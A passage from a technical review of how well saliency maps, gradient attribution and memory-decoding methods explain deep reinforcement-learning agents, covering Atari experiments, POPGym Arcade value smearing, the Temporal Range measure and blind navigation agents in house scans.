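All four manipulations lowered the total reward, by differing amounts, usually because the agent died early. Yet the saliency of the display changed over time almost as it did in normal play. Even at the highest correlation, 0.274, one difference accounts for only about 7.5% of the variance in the other. Gradient maps gave similar correlations, 0.26 to 0.29, for three of the manipulations.

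The text of the paper describes the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant for all but one manipulation, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values are too low. They match a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent observations, but successive steps of a game are not independent. The researchers also froze the reward and set the saliency to zero after a death, which may have created some correlation. None of this changes the main finding that the relationship is weak.

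The saliency maps correctly marked the score as important, since the agent played worse when the researchers falsified it. But the maps didn't show what the agent used the score for, and they gave almost no indication of how much worse the agent would play after each manipulation.

Saliency can stay the same while behaviour changes. Suppose the logit for "turn" is 0.02s − 1, where s is the displayed score, and the only other action has a logit of 0. The agent turns with a probability of 27% when the display shows 0 and 73% when it shows 100. The logit's derivative with respect to s is 0.02 in both cases, so a gradient map is equally bright. The map is correct, but finding out which way the score pushes the agent requires a different measurement.

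### Near and distant enemies

Enemies in Amidar seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to pick out nearby enemies and so avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first checked whether the pattern was real. Over 1,000 frames, they compared each of the five enemies' distance from the player with its brightness on the object maps. The clearest case was one enemy with a correlation of −0.275, meaning that it was somewhat brighter when closer. Two others were slightly brighter when further away. (The results also list −0.298 for another enemy, but the p-value beside it, 0.35, fits a correlation of about −0.03, so this is probably a misprint.)

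They then moved bright enemies closer to the player or further away and measured again. The correlations fell between −0.063 and 0.039, and none differed significantly from zero.

In ordinary play, the blur-based maps showed all five enemies a little brighter when they were closer to the agent, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, although the paper's summary reports no correlation. An observer who thought they saw this pattern may therefore have been right. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship disappeared for four of them. A small effect of −0.126 remained for the fifth, which had the most data. One possible explanation is that enemies tend to come close at particular points on the agent's route, where something else makes the map brighter.

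### Which failures come from time

Several of these problems would also affect an image classifier. A network might recognise dogs only in the left half of a photograph, and mirroring the photograph would expose this, as mirroring the wall did in Breakout. Unrealistic altered images are a problem for classifiers too, and people struggle to use saliency maps in both settings. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the maps helped people learn some of the features an image classifier was sensitive to, but helped them very little to predict its output for new images.

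Over an episode of Amidar, the score rises as the player advances along its route and the enemies move through their patterns. If a saliency map brightens at some point, it will coincide with many of these changes. In Breakout, the map brightens after the tunnel forms, so it is tempting to infer that one caused the other. A set of unrelated photographs has no order in time to suggest such a cause.

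Each saliency map also explains the output for only one frame, while "aiming" and "avoiding enemies" describe sequences of actions over many frames. In Amidar, a false score might change only a few actions, but each one alters what happens next, and the agent can die hundreds of steps later. The saliency of the score display at any single step need not reflect this later effect.

### Checking the maps without a human reader

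When a claim based on a saliency map turns out to be false, either the map misrepresented the network or the person misread the map. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that the Breakout and Amidar experiments rely on people inspecting maps by hand. In the 2022 journal version, they add that such experiments can't distinguish these two errors. They therefore tested the maps by computation alone, using five perturbation methods on 1,000 frames from each of four games.

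Their agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which output a Q-value for each action. This is the predicted return if the agent takes that action now and then follows its policy. One can split it into two parts:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

V(s) is the value of situation s, and the advantage A(s, a) is how much higher or lower the value of taking action a in s is than V(s). A region of the screen may have a large effect on V without affecting the choice of action.

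The first test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A faithful map should change completely. Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the decision. Using black circles instead of blur gave much the same result, so the blur was not the cause. The problem was the score, which adds up the squared changes over all actions. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action, the maps depended far more on the learned weights.

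One of the five methods, SARFA, deals with this by design. It combines two quantities for each altered frame:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), where K = 1 / (1 + D)

Δp is the fall in the probability of the chosen action. D measures how much the relative preferences among the other actions shift, so K is close to 1 if they barely change. A region scores highly if altering it affects the chosen action and little else. The previous section described a blur that raises every logit by 1 and scores 3 without affecting behaviour. SARFA would score it 0, because Δp is 0.

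The second test starts with a frame in which every pixel is black or random noise. It restores the pixels about 1.2% at a time, brightest on the map first, and tracks the network's output. If the map has picked out the right pixels, the output rises early and the area under its curve is large. These are the average areas for Pac-Man, with a randomly generated map for comparison:

| Method | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
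|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square (occlusion) | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blur (Greydanus and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE (many random masks) | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

No method was best throughout. When the hidden pixels were black, occlusion did best on the Q-value and SARFA on the advantage. With noise, both did worse than the random map. This was partly because methods that used black to make their maps did well when the test also used black. When occlusion used grey squares instead, it scored 2.98 on the Q-value with noise, but its results with black fell to about the level of a random map. Scores also varied widely between frames, often more than between methods, so small gaps in the table mean little.

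This makes the bright score in Amidar less surprising. Every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the in-game score, and Huber and colleagues attribute this to the score being a good indicator of V. A bright score may therefore reflect the agent's estimate of how well the game is going, with no effect on its next action. But the false scores changed how the Amidar agent played, which rules out that explanation for this agent.

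The benchmark checks whether a saliency map is faithful to one output for one input. A method could do well on both tests and still mislead a viewer about the agent's strategy.

### What viewers learn from maps and from clips

The inventors of object saliency tested their maps on people in 2018. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* reports that viewers predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour about as well from plain screenshots as with the maps. Huber and colleagues cite further evidence that simply showing users saliency maps may not be enough, some of it from a user study that combined the maps with short summaries of how an agent behaves across an episode.

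In that study, 133 people watched clips of three Pac-Man agents. One agent was trained on the normal score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Half of the participants saw randomly chosen moments. The other half saw moments that an algorithm picked because the agent's best action had a much higher Q-value than its second-best, with near-duplicates left out. About half of each group also saw saliency maps overlaid on the game in green. Everyone then named the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for correct choices and losing points for wrong ones. They also picked the better player from pairs of agents.

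| | Random clips | Random clips and maps | Selected clips | Selected clips and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for naming important objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices of better player | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Selecting the clips made a larger difference than adding maps. It improved the object scores whether or not people had maps, and it helped people without maps pick the better player. Adding maps had no statistically significant effect on either task. The rise from 54% to 65% came closest to significance (p = 0.062).

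The maps did seem to help when people described the agents' strategies in their own words. With selected clips, these descriptions averaged a score of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, although this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.088). The selected clips helped people recognise what an agent was trying to get, such as power pills. The maps helped them notice that it relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man, but all three agents did this, so the maps could do little to help people tell them apart. An agent's goal was visible in its actions over a few seconds of play, which a heat map of a single moment doesn't show.

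### Saliency as a source of predictions

Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps useful as an exploratory tool for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers must then test by other means. A recent paper, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts this into practice, using numbers instead of the impression a heat map gives. The researchers labelled the objects in 50 frames, added up the saliency within each object and tracked the totals through training. They then changed the game to see whether the totals predicted anything.

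In Breakout, agents trained with the DQN and QR-DQN algorithms ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the scores of the DQN and QR-DQN agents fell sharply, nearly to zero in the worst cases, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had received little saliency, made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

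They also built a version of Pong with two balls and let agents go for only one of them. The agents usually chose the ball with more saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Some agents kept chasing a ball that had never earned them anything, and the maps had shown substantial saliency on that ball too.

This is the best defence of saliency on agents so far, because the maps were made first and the agents' behaviour then matched them. However, the Breakout result rests on a comparison between two pairs of algorithms, which also differ in other ways. The method also requires someone to decide in advance what counts as an object, and the researchers note that it may miss relations such as distance and velocity. The Amidar claim about nearby enemies concerned distance. Averaging over a fixed set of frames also discards the order of events, so the results can show that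 an agent depends on the bricks but not when in a rally it does so.

Other researchers have tested agents on altered games without using saliency maps. Blüml and colleagues made Atari games easier, in ways that shouldn't hurt a person's play, and found that agents trained with a range of algorithms did much worse. A test like this exposes a shortcut without anyone having to interpret a heat map, although someone still has to guess which change will expose it.

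None of this supplies a known correct answer to compare a saliency map with. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) try to provide one for the game, though not for the agent. They rebuilt the Atari console in software that reproduces the memory and screen of 64 games exactly and also supplies approximate gradients. A researcher can use it to ask which byte of memory accounts for a given pixel, then check the answer against the console's known workings. So far they have demonstrated this on the path from the joystick to the screen. They have not yet applied it to an agent, and the workings of the agent's network would still be unknown even if the console were fully understood.

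### Altering the game for an agent that remembers

The agents in the Breakout and Amidar experiments were feed-forward, and Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would work poorly on recurrent ones. If a researcher moves the tunnel at step 500, the old wall drops out of a feed-forward agent's input within a few frames. A recurrent agent may still hold the old wall in its hidden state while it receives frames showing the new one, so its next action could reflect either wall or the conflict between them. With a new false score every 5 to 20 steps, as in Amidar, traces of earlier scores would accumulate in the hidden state.

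The researcher could instead make the change at the start of the episode, so that the agent builds its memory from the altered game. But the agent may then act differently from the first step and never reach the situation under study. The researcher could also edit the memory directly, as researchers later did with the internal plans of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It helps to know which earlier frames shaped a memory before editing it.

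## Attributing a decision to earlier frames through memory

The obvious way to find out which frames shaped a memory is to compute gradients back through it. Single-frame attribution treats the hidden state as a constant. If one treats it instead as the result of everything the agent has received, the chain rule gives a derivative for every past frame. For an output y at step n and a frame x from an earlier step t:

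∂yₙ/∂xₜ = (∂yₙ/∂hₙ) (∂hₙ/∂hₙ₋₁) … (∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) (∂hₜ/∂xₜ)

Training a recurrent network already involves products like this one, so computing it takes little compute. Each earlier frame gets its own saliency map, with no need to choose a mask or a blur.

Gradients can be smallest for the frame that decided an action, as they are for the corridor agent from the section on Atari. The agent's hidden state keeps nine tenths of its value at each step, and its turn logit is five times the hidden state. At step 10, the logit's gradient is 5 for the last frame, which is blank, and 5 × 0.9⁹, or 1.94, for the first frame, which contained the cue that decided the turn. Both derivatives are correct, because a faint signal in frame 10 would move the logit more than the same signal in frame 1. But this network is linear, so the gradients depend only on each frame's age and would be the same if the cue had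 never appeared.

Multiplying each gradient by its frame's contents fixes this case, giving 1.94 for the cue and 0 for every blank. But in a real game no frame is all zeros, so someone has to decide what counts as an empty frame. The gradient may also change a lot between that frame and the one the agent received.

### Gradients that fade with time

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) studied this fading in LSTMs that classify time series, in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They made artificial data with 100 features over 100 time steps, all random noise except for one block, where they added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Because they knew this block was the part of the input that mattered, they could score from 0 to 1 how well the saliency map matched it.

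| Steps with the informative block | Accuracy | Match of saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. With two classes, 53.4% is close to guessing, so the network had probably not learned to use the early block, and an empty map would be a fair description of it. The middle row is the real problem for the method. That network was almost always right, which it could only manage by using the block, yet its map missed the block completely. (The scores run low throughout. The best network in this comparison reached only 0.124.)

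Ismail and colleagues trace the fading to the LSTM's forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its stored contents the network keeps at each step. Once the other terms in the chain become negligible, the gradient shrinks by roughly this factor per step. For a frame 70 steps back, a gate of 0.9 multiplies the gradient by about 0.0006 and a gate of 0.99 multiplies it by about 0.49, so a network that learns to keep its gate close to 1 may show much less fading.

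The same pattern appeared in brain scans. People performed a task in a scanner and then rested, and an LSTM had to identify the task. The rest period held no useful information, since networks trained on it alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the top tenth of features in the LSTM's saliency map came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%, while removing the features that a modified network's map ranked highest lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%. So the LSTM depended on earlier activity that its own gradients ranked low.

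The modification lets the LSTM draw on all previous inputs at each step, which gives gradients a direct path to earlier inputs. With this change, the match was between 0.10 and 0.13 wherever the block was. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) changes the training procedure instead, and also reports an LSTM whose maps no longer favour late steps. Both remedies produce a new network, so the maps would explain that network rather than an agent that already exists.

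### The same cue in two frames

A gradient can also be tiny because other frames carry the same information. Suppose an agent sees a cue of 1 in each of two frames, and its turn logit is 5 × tanh(3(x₁ + x₂)). The tanh function levels off at 1, so one cue produces almost the same logit as two.

| Change to the input | Turn logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | n/a |
| Remove the cue from frame 1 | 4.98 | 0.0003 |
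| Remove the cue from frame 2 | 4.98 | 0.0003 |
| Remove both cues | 0 | 12.5 |

The score is half the squared change in the logit, as in the Atari maps. The gradient is no more informative, at about 0.0004 for each frame. Neither frame appears to matter under either method, although the two together decide the turn.

The problem of the dog with two visible ears, from the first section, is normal in games because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If a ball stays on screen for ten frames, an agent could work out its velocity from a few of them. Removing one frame at a time may then give ten small scores, even though the ball's path determines where the paddle goes.

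Scoring groups of frames helps if one can find the right groups, but an episode of 1,000 frames has 499,500 pairs alone. Researchers have tried several shortcuts on other kinds of time series. *What went wrong and when?* (2020) scores a chosen set of observations jointly, by how well it accounts for a shift in the model's predictions when the rest are missing. Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, look for the stretch of time in which a feature matters most, then test whether the order of the values inside it matters. A single stretch would suit the ball, whose records are all next to each other, but would work much less well for a cue that appears at steps 1 and 400, because any stretch containing both appearances also contains everything between them.

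### Games in which the past should not matter

The examples so far used toy agents and artificial data, where the right attribution is known. For a trained agent, we usually don't know which earlier frames should matter. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *POPGym Arcade*, avoid this problem by building each game in two versions. Both versions have the same rules, rewards, actions, frame size and frame format, and differ only in how much of the game each frame shows.

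In Battleship, for example, the agent moves a cursor over a grid and fires at hidden ships. The fully observable version marks every past hit and miss. The partially observable version shows only the mark under the cursor, so the agent has to remember where it has fired to avoid wasting shots. The same network design can train on either version.

In the fully observable version, the correct attribution to earlier frames is known. The current frame contains everything that affects future rewards, so the best possible Q-values depend on that frame alone, and their gradient with respect to any earlier frame is zero. In the partially observable version, an agent needs some of its old frames, and several choices of which to use may be equally good, so a nonzero gradient on an old frame could be right or wrong.

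To compare agents, Wang and colleagues reduce each frame's saliency map to one number. They add up the absolute gradients over all pixels and all actions, and then divide by the total over the episode so far:

δ(t) = z(t) / [ z(0) + z(1) + … + z(n) ], where z(t) = Σₐ ‖∂Q(n, a)/∂oₜ‖₁

Here Q(n, a) is the Q-value of action a at step n, and oₜ is the frame from step t. The recall density is the average of δ over many episodes. To combine episodes of different lengths, time is rescaled so that each episode runs from 0 to 1. In a fully observable game, a network that had learned the best possible Q-values would have all its recall density on the current frame.

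Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of memory network, from gated recurrent units (GRUs) to transformers. In the fully observable games, all of them spread recall density across old frames, which the researchers call value smearing. It happened even in CartPole, where the agent only has to balance a pole on a moving cart. The recurrent networks had a connection that bypassed memory, so their design did not force them to use the past.

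Agents trained with DQN, which learns from stored experience, had the same problem. With PPO, which trains the policy directly, the action probabilities depended on old frames in a similar way. Wang and colleagues also set the discount factor to 0, so that the network had to predict only the immediate reward. The gradients were still spread across old frames, so the difficulty of estimating distant rewards can't be the whole explanation.

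The corridor agent can show either smearing or its apparent opposite, vanishing saliency, depending on how fast its memory fades. Its hidden state keeps nine tenths of its contents at each step, and at step 10 its recall density is 15% on the last frame and 6% on the cue. If the hidden state kept everything, each of the ten frames would get 10%. The cue doesn't stand out from the blanks in either case, so a smeared recall density would be a poor guide to which frames this agent had used. The same may or may not be true of the agents in POPGym Arcade.

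### Is the smear in the map or in the agent?

Recall density could exaggerate how much a network depends on old frames, because it records only each frame's share of the total gradient. It can't invent a dependence, since the gradient is an exact property of the network. Suppose the Q-value is 5 × tanh(3x), where x = 2 comes from the current frame, plus 0.001 times a signal of 1 from each of nine old frames. Because tanh is nearly flat there, the current frame has a gradient of only 0.0004 and gets about 4% of the recall density, while the old frames share the other 96%. Yet erasing the current frame would lower the Q-value by 5, and erasing all nine old frames would lower it by 0.009.

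To test whether old frames had an appreciable effect, Wang and colleagues recorded an episode of CartPole without noise. They then added random noise to a single frame, fed the sequence back through the network, and compared the Q-values later in the episode. Because the rest of the sequence was identical, only the noisy frame could have caused a difference.

Both the Q-values and the preferred action changed. In Wang and colleagues' longer tests with a linear recurrent unit (LRU), the noise could still change the agent's choice 50 and 100 steps later. Tests on a PPO agent with a GRU and a DQN agent with a linear transformer gave similar results. Wang and colleagues describe the hidden state as contaminated. At least for these agents, the smeared gradients reflect a real dependence and are not just a result of dividing by a small total.

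It is less clear how much ordinary old frames matter. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the noise obscures the picture. A network may react badly to noise it would never see in the game while making little use of normal frames from the same period. An early version of the paper describes the experiment as a proof of concept, not a rigorous analysis.

A better test would take two normal episodes that reach the same frame in a fully observable game and swap the agent's hidden states, as in activation patching. The optimal Q-values would be identical in both episodes, so any change in the agent's Q-values after the swap would come from ordinary history that should no longer matter.

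Some evidence suggests that ordinary history can harm an agent's performance. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) has agents attempt the same maze many times and compares keeping their memory between attempts with wiping it. Two versions of one memory design ended up reaching only a few goals per measurement window when they kept their memory, but stayed near their early level when it was wiped. A GRU agent did about equally well either way, and one of the paper's own designs did better when it kept its memory. The paper treats these comparisons as descriptive because it reports only point estimates.

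### A correct estimate can still depend on old frames

Smeared gradients don't necessarily mean that an agent has learned its game badly, even though the project page for the benchmark, *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*, describes such agents as "memorizing noise rather than extracting state". The LRU agent averaged 0.99 out of a possible 1 on the easy version of fully observable CartPole, as did a network without any memory, so the smearing hardly affected the LRU's score there.

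A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose an agent needs to know its position p, which is visible in every frame, and each move shifts it by a known amount. Consider two ways to compute the position:

- Read p from the current frame.
- Take half of that reading and add half of the position worked out from the previous frame and the last move.

The two methods give the same answer in every episode the agent can experience, so training rewards them equally. But the second method puts half its gradient on the previous frame, and it fails if someone corrupts that frame. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity to that frame, and the network's answers are correct for the game. However, the network should not be expected to match the best possible Q-values on sequences that never occurred in training.

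So the ground truth from the fully observable games applies to an ideal solution. We can use it to determine which frames an agent could safely ignore, but not which frames a particular agent uses, which is what attribution is supposed to find out.

Results on NoisyPole, a version of CartPole with noisy images, also cast doubt on the ideal itself. On the hardest setting of the game's fully observable version, the network without memory scored 0.70, while the seven memory networks scored between 0.86 and 0.97, probably because averaging over several frames removes some of the noise. If so, the game is not fully observable from a single frame in practice, and some of the recall density on old frames is justified.

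Elsewhere, networks with memory often scored lower than those without it. In the easy, fully observable version of Breakout, the network without memory scored 0.86, the LRU 0.77 and the transformer −0.58. Smearing may contribute to these lower scores, but the comparison can't establish that, because some memory networks are also harder to train.

The design of recurrent networks may cause part of the smearing. An LRU works much like the corridor agent on a larger scale. It multiplies each number in its hidden state by a factor of magnitude less than 1 and adds the new input, so every frame leaves a trace that fades gradually. The later layers have to learn to ignore these traces, and the position example shows that training may not teach them to.

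Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, give some support to this idea. They left the recurrent part of the network at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. In a task where the agent must repeat a one-bit cue from the start at the end, the untrained LRU succeeded every time with delays of up to 256 steps, compared with 512 for a trained one. Untrained and trained GRUs both managed 128. On four partially observable games from POPGym Arcade, the untrained LRU averaged 0.694 and the trained one 0.624. So a hidden state can carry old frames for hundreds of steps without being trained to treat them as relevant. The researchers did not compute gradients for these agents, so their results don't show whether the recall densities are smeared in the same way.

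### One number for how far back an agent looks

Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, use the same gradients to estimate how many steps back a policy looks on average. They take a window of T steps. For a frame at step t and a later output at step s, let ‖J(s, t)‖ be the overall size of the derivative of that output with respect to that frame. The weight of frame t is its average influence on all later outputs in the window:

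w(t) = [ ‖J(t+1, t)‖ + ‖J(t+2, t)‖ + … + ‖J(T, t)‖ ] / (T − t)

Temporal Range is the average of the lag T − t under these weights:

Temporal Range = Σ w(t) (T − t) / Σ w(t)

To calibrate the measure, they used the Copy-k task, in which the agent must output what it observed exactly k steps ago. An accurate measure of how far back a successful agent looks should therefore be close to k. They trained agents with four kinds of recurrent network: a GRU, an LSTM, long expressive memory (LEM) and a state-space model called LinOSS. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, shows the value their formula gives for a policy that copies perfectly at every step, with equal strength each time, in a window of 32 steps.

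| True lag k | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS | Perfect copying (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 17.3 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 18.4 |

For a true lag of 1, the measured values run from 8.4 to 12.3 steps, and the paper's calibration table gives average errors of 7.4 to 11.3 steps for this task. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the overestimates for LEM and LinOSS to slowly fading components in those networks. These components may contribute, but the formula would produce most of the error even for a perfect agent.

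When a policy always copies the previous frame, frame t affects only the output at step t + 1. If the derivative of that output with respect to frame t has size 1, averaging over the T − t later outputs gives w(t) = 1/(T − t). The formula then multiplies this weight by T − t, the distance from the frame to the end of the window, although the output it affected is only one step away. With T = 32, each of the 31 frames before the last adds 1 to the numerator, and the denominator is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/31, or about 4.03. The result is 31/4.03, or about 7.7.

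The paper's list of settings gives the window length as 32. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tried a version of the score that provides a check. It uses each frame's largest influence on any later output instead of the average. Under that version, every frame in the copying example has a weight of 1, so the score is the average of the numbers from 1 to 31, which is 16. For a true lag of 1, they report values between 15.5 and 16.0. They preferred the average because this version gave similar values for most tasks. The same mismatch between the lag and the output explains why so many of the values are near 16.

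Their appendix contains a proof that Temporal Range equals k exactly in the copying task. The proof assumes that every output except the last is zero. The only nonzero output is then at the end of the window, so T − t is the true lag. But an agent doing the task has to produce an output at every step.

The GRU has the smallest calibration error at k = 10, about 2.3 steps, but its score of 12.2 may be close to 10 because it had not learned to look back far enough. A perfect copier would score 18.4 there, and the GRU earned less than half of the maximum return.

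It also affects the results for CartPole, where old frames should hardly matter. If a policy's influence pattern stays the same throughout a 32-step window, the policy scores 7.7 when it uses only the previous frame, and it can't score lower if it uses any past frame. The scores of 9.9 for LEM and 9.6 for the LSTM are therefore compatible with a much shorter memory, although Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that these networks "genuinely rely on longer history". The GRU scored 1.9, which is possible under this formula only if its sensitivity to past frames varied over the window.

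### Cutting the history instead

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also measured memory by intervention. At every step, they discarded the agent's hidden state and rebuilt it from only the last m frames, and they recorded the return for several values of m. These window ablations avoid the problem of redundant frames for frames outside the window, because they remove all the older copies of a cue together.

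In the copying task, the best window sizes were consistent with the true lag. With a lag of 1, the GRU did best with two frames, the current one and the one before it, although its Temporal Range was 8.4. With a lag of 10, an agent needs 11 frames, and all four networks did best with 16, the smallest size tested that was large enough. In CartPole, the LSTM, whose Temporal Range was 9.6, did best with a single frame, and LEM did best with four.

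The paper offers another test as evidence that Temporal Range identifies how much history an agent needs. The researchers measured Temporal Range in small LEM networks, then gave larger ones a window of that length plus one frame, rounded up, or half that window. For a lag of 10, the estimate was 16.6 steps, so the windows were 18 and 9 frames. Performance was 0.98 with 18 frames and 0.05 with 9. The task requires 11 frames, which would explain both results, so the test can't show that the estimate was accurate.

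For a lag of 3, shortening the window from 14 frames to 7 lowered performance from 0.97 to 0.84, even though the shorter window still contained the frame to copy. The drop must therefore have another cause, perhaps that the network had never worked with a memory built from so few frames. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest the same explanation for a loss of performance in CartPole when the agents had only the current frame. A window ablation can thus make an agent seem to need more history than it does.

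Rebuilding the memory from recent frames can also improve performance. In a version of CartPole with noisy observations and part of the state hidden, the large LEM network scored 0.47 at the end of training with its memory running continuously. When the researchers rebuilt the memory from the last 14 frames, it scored 0.95. This fits the idea that old frames had contaminated the hidden state. But the 0.47 comes from training and the 0.95 from a separate evaluation, so differences between training and evaluation may explain some of the gap.

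When a policy's gradients are unavailable, the paper proposes training a small LEM network on the same task and measuring its Temporal Range instead. But four networks on the same CartPole task had Temporal Ranges from 1.9 to 12.4, so the substitute's value may differ from the original agent's.

The error in the lag itself has a simple fix, which is to weight each derivative by s − t, the distance between the frame and the output it affects:

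Corrected range = Σ ‖J(s, t)‖ (s − t) / Σ ‖J(s, t)‖

The sums run over all pairs with t < s ≤ T. A policy that copies from k steps ago scores exactly k, however long the window. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) similarly tracks both times by scoring an observation's effect on each later prediction separately before combining the scores. For the corridor agent, the corrected range would still reflect how slowly the memory fades, not when the cue appeared. It would also be the same whether the hidden state held "turn left" or "turn right", so one has to read the hidden state itself to find out which instruction it held.

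## Reading the memory of agents that navigate without sight

A hidden state is a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers. The most direct way to read one is to draw it, as Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) did in *DRLViz*. Their tool shows an agent's memory as a heat map, with a row for each unit and a column for each time step, alongside the agent's view, position and action probabilities. They used it to examine an agent with a 128-unit memory that played a version of the video game Doom in which it had to collect four items in a fixed order.

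Three experts used the tool to look for units that changed at informative moments. One unit became active when the agent first saw a health pack and stayed active until the agent had collected the pack and a piece of armour, so the expert interpreted it as a flag for "health pack seen". Another expert thought a unit recorded whether the agent had seen the green armour. After watching more episodes, the expert concluded that the unit recorded seeing any armour, and then that it also recorded collecting the green armour. Jaunet and colleagues treat such readings as hypotheses to test outside the tool. On a simpler Doom task, they zeroed the less active half of a 512-unit memory, and the agent survived for 494 steps on average instead of 504. Much of that memory was therefore idle or redundant.

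### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) uses a task in which agents must keep almost all useful information in memory. The agents must reach a given point, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start, in 3D scans of real houses. They have no camera or touch sensor. At each step, an agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start, which the simulator calculates by adding up its movements. It also receives its previous action and a signal when it is close to the goal. It can move forward 25 cm, turn by 10 degrees or stop, and it has 2,000 steps to stop within 20 cm of the goal.

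The frames contain no walls, doors or furniture. The agent can detect a wall only by trying to move forward and finding that its position has not changed as expected, which takes two frames. A saliency map of the current frame could score little besides the coordinates.

The network is a three-layer LSTM whose hidden state has 3,072 numbers. Training rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal and reaching it, but not for building a map. In 1,008 test episodes in 18 new houses, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, measured as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, with failures counting as zero. Another research group's agent, which had a depth camera, had a similar success rate of 94.0% but an efficiency of 83.0%. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way had an efficiency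 of 46%, even with an oracle that supplied the better direction at each wall.

The agent was tested in houses it had not been trained in, so any information it had about their layout had to be in its hidden state, not its weights. When Wijmans and colleagues instead trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised near-shortest routes there but never reached the goal in a new house.

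To find out how much history the agent needs, they used window ablations like those in the previous section, keeping only the last k frames. With only the current frame, success fell to nearly 0%. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, over which the agent travels 89 metres on average. The exact figure is uncertain, because an agent that had actually started k steps ago might have acted differently. Agents trained with a fixed window did better than the original agent restricted to the same window. But even with 256 steps, the longest window that was practical to train, these agents did not match one with unlimited memory. Long windows also made training harder, which may explain part of the gap.

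### Handing the memory to a second agent

These results show that old frames matter, but they don't show what information the agent has drawn from them. Wijmans and colleagues adapted an experiment in which a person carries a chimpanzee around, shows it where to find food and then sets it free. The chimpanzee takes shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's steps.

In their version, an agent travels from a start S to a goal T. The researchers copy its final hidden state into a second agent of the same design, place this successor at S and send it to T. The successor learns to use the memories it receives during its own training, which does not affect what the first agent stores.

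The successor's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. This comparison somewhat overstates the memory's benefit, because the successor attempts only the episodes that the first agent completed. Leaving out failures would by itself raise the first agent's score to about 66%. A successor that started with a memory of all zeros scored about 72%, so the transplanted memory added about 13 points of efficiency. It also raised the success rate by 4 points.

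As a second control, the researchers moved a network with random weights along the first agent's route, so that it received the same frames, and transplanted its memory. This memory was no more useful than one filled with zeros, so the first agent had learned to store its experience in a form that another agent could use. The first agent's memory helped just as much on the return from T to S, which a bare list of past actions would not readily explain.

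Much of the gain came from cutting out detours. In 216 hand-labelled episodes, 62% of the first agent's routes contained at least one excursion, a stretch that roughly loops back on itself, and the average excursion took 101 steps. Successors with the real memory removed far more of these loops than the controls did. These successors also crossed places the first agent had not visited. In episodes where the first agent's route was inefficient, they were on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on it. That is little more than one step forward, and Wijmans and colleagues give no comparable figure for the controls, so the removal of loops is the stronger result.

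### Decoding the floor plan and the route

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder, a separate neural network, to draw a plan of the house from the agent's final hidden state. The plan marks which places within 2.5 metres of the route are open and which are blocked. They scored its overlap with the true plan by dividing the area that both plans mark by the area that either marks. They repeated the test on an agent with a depth camera, for which they also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on open and blocked places.

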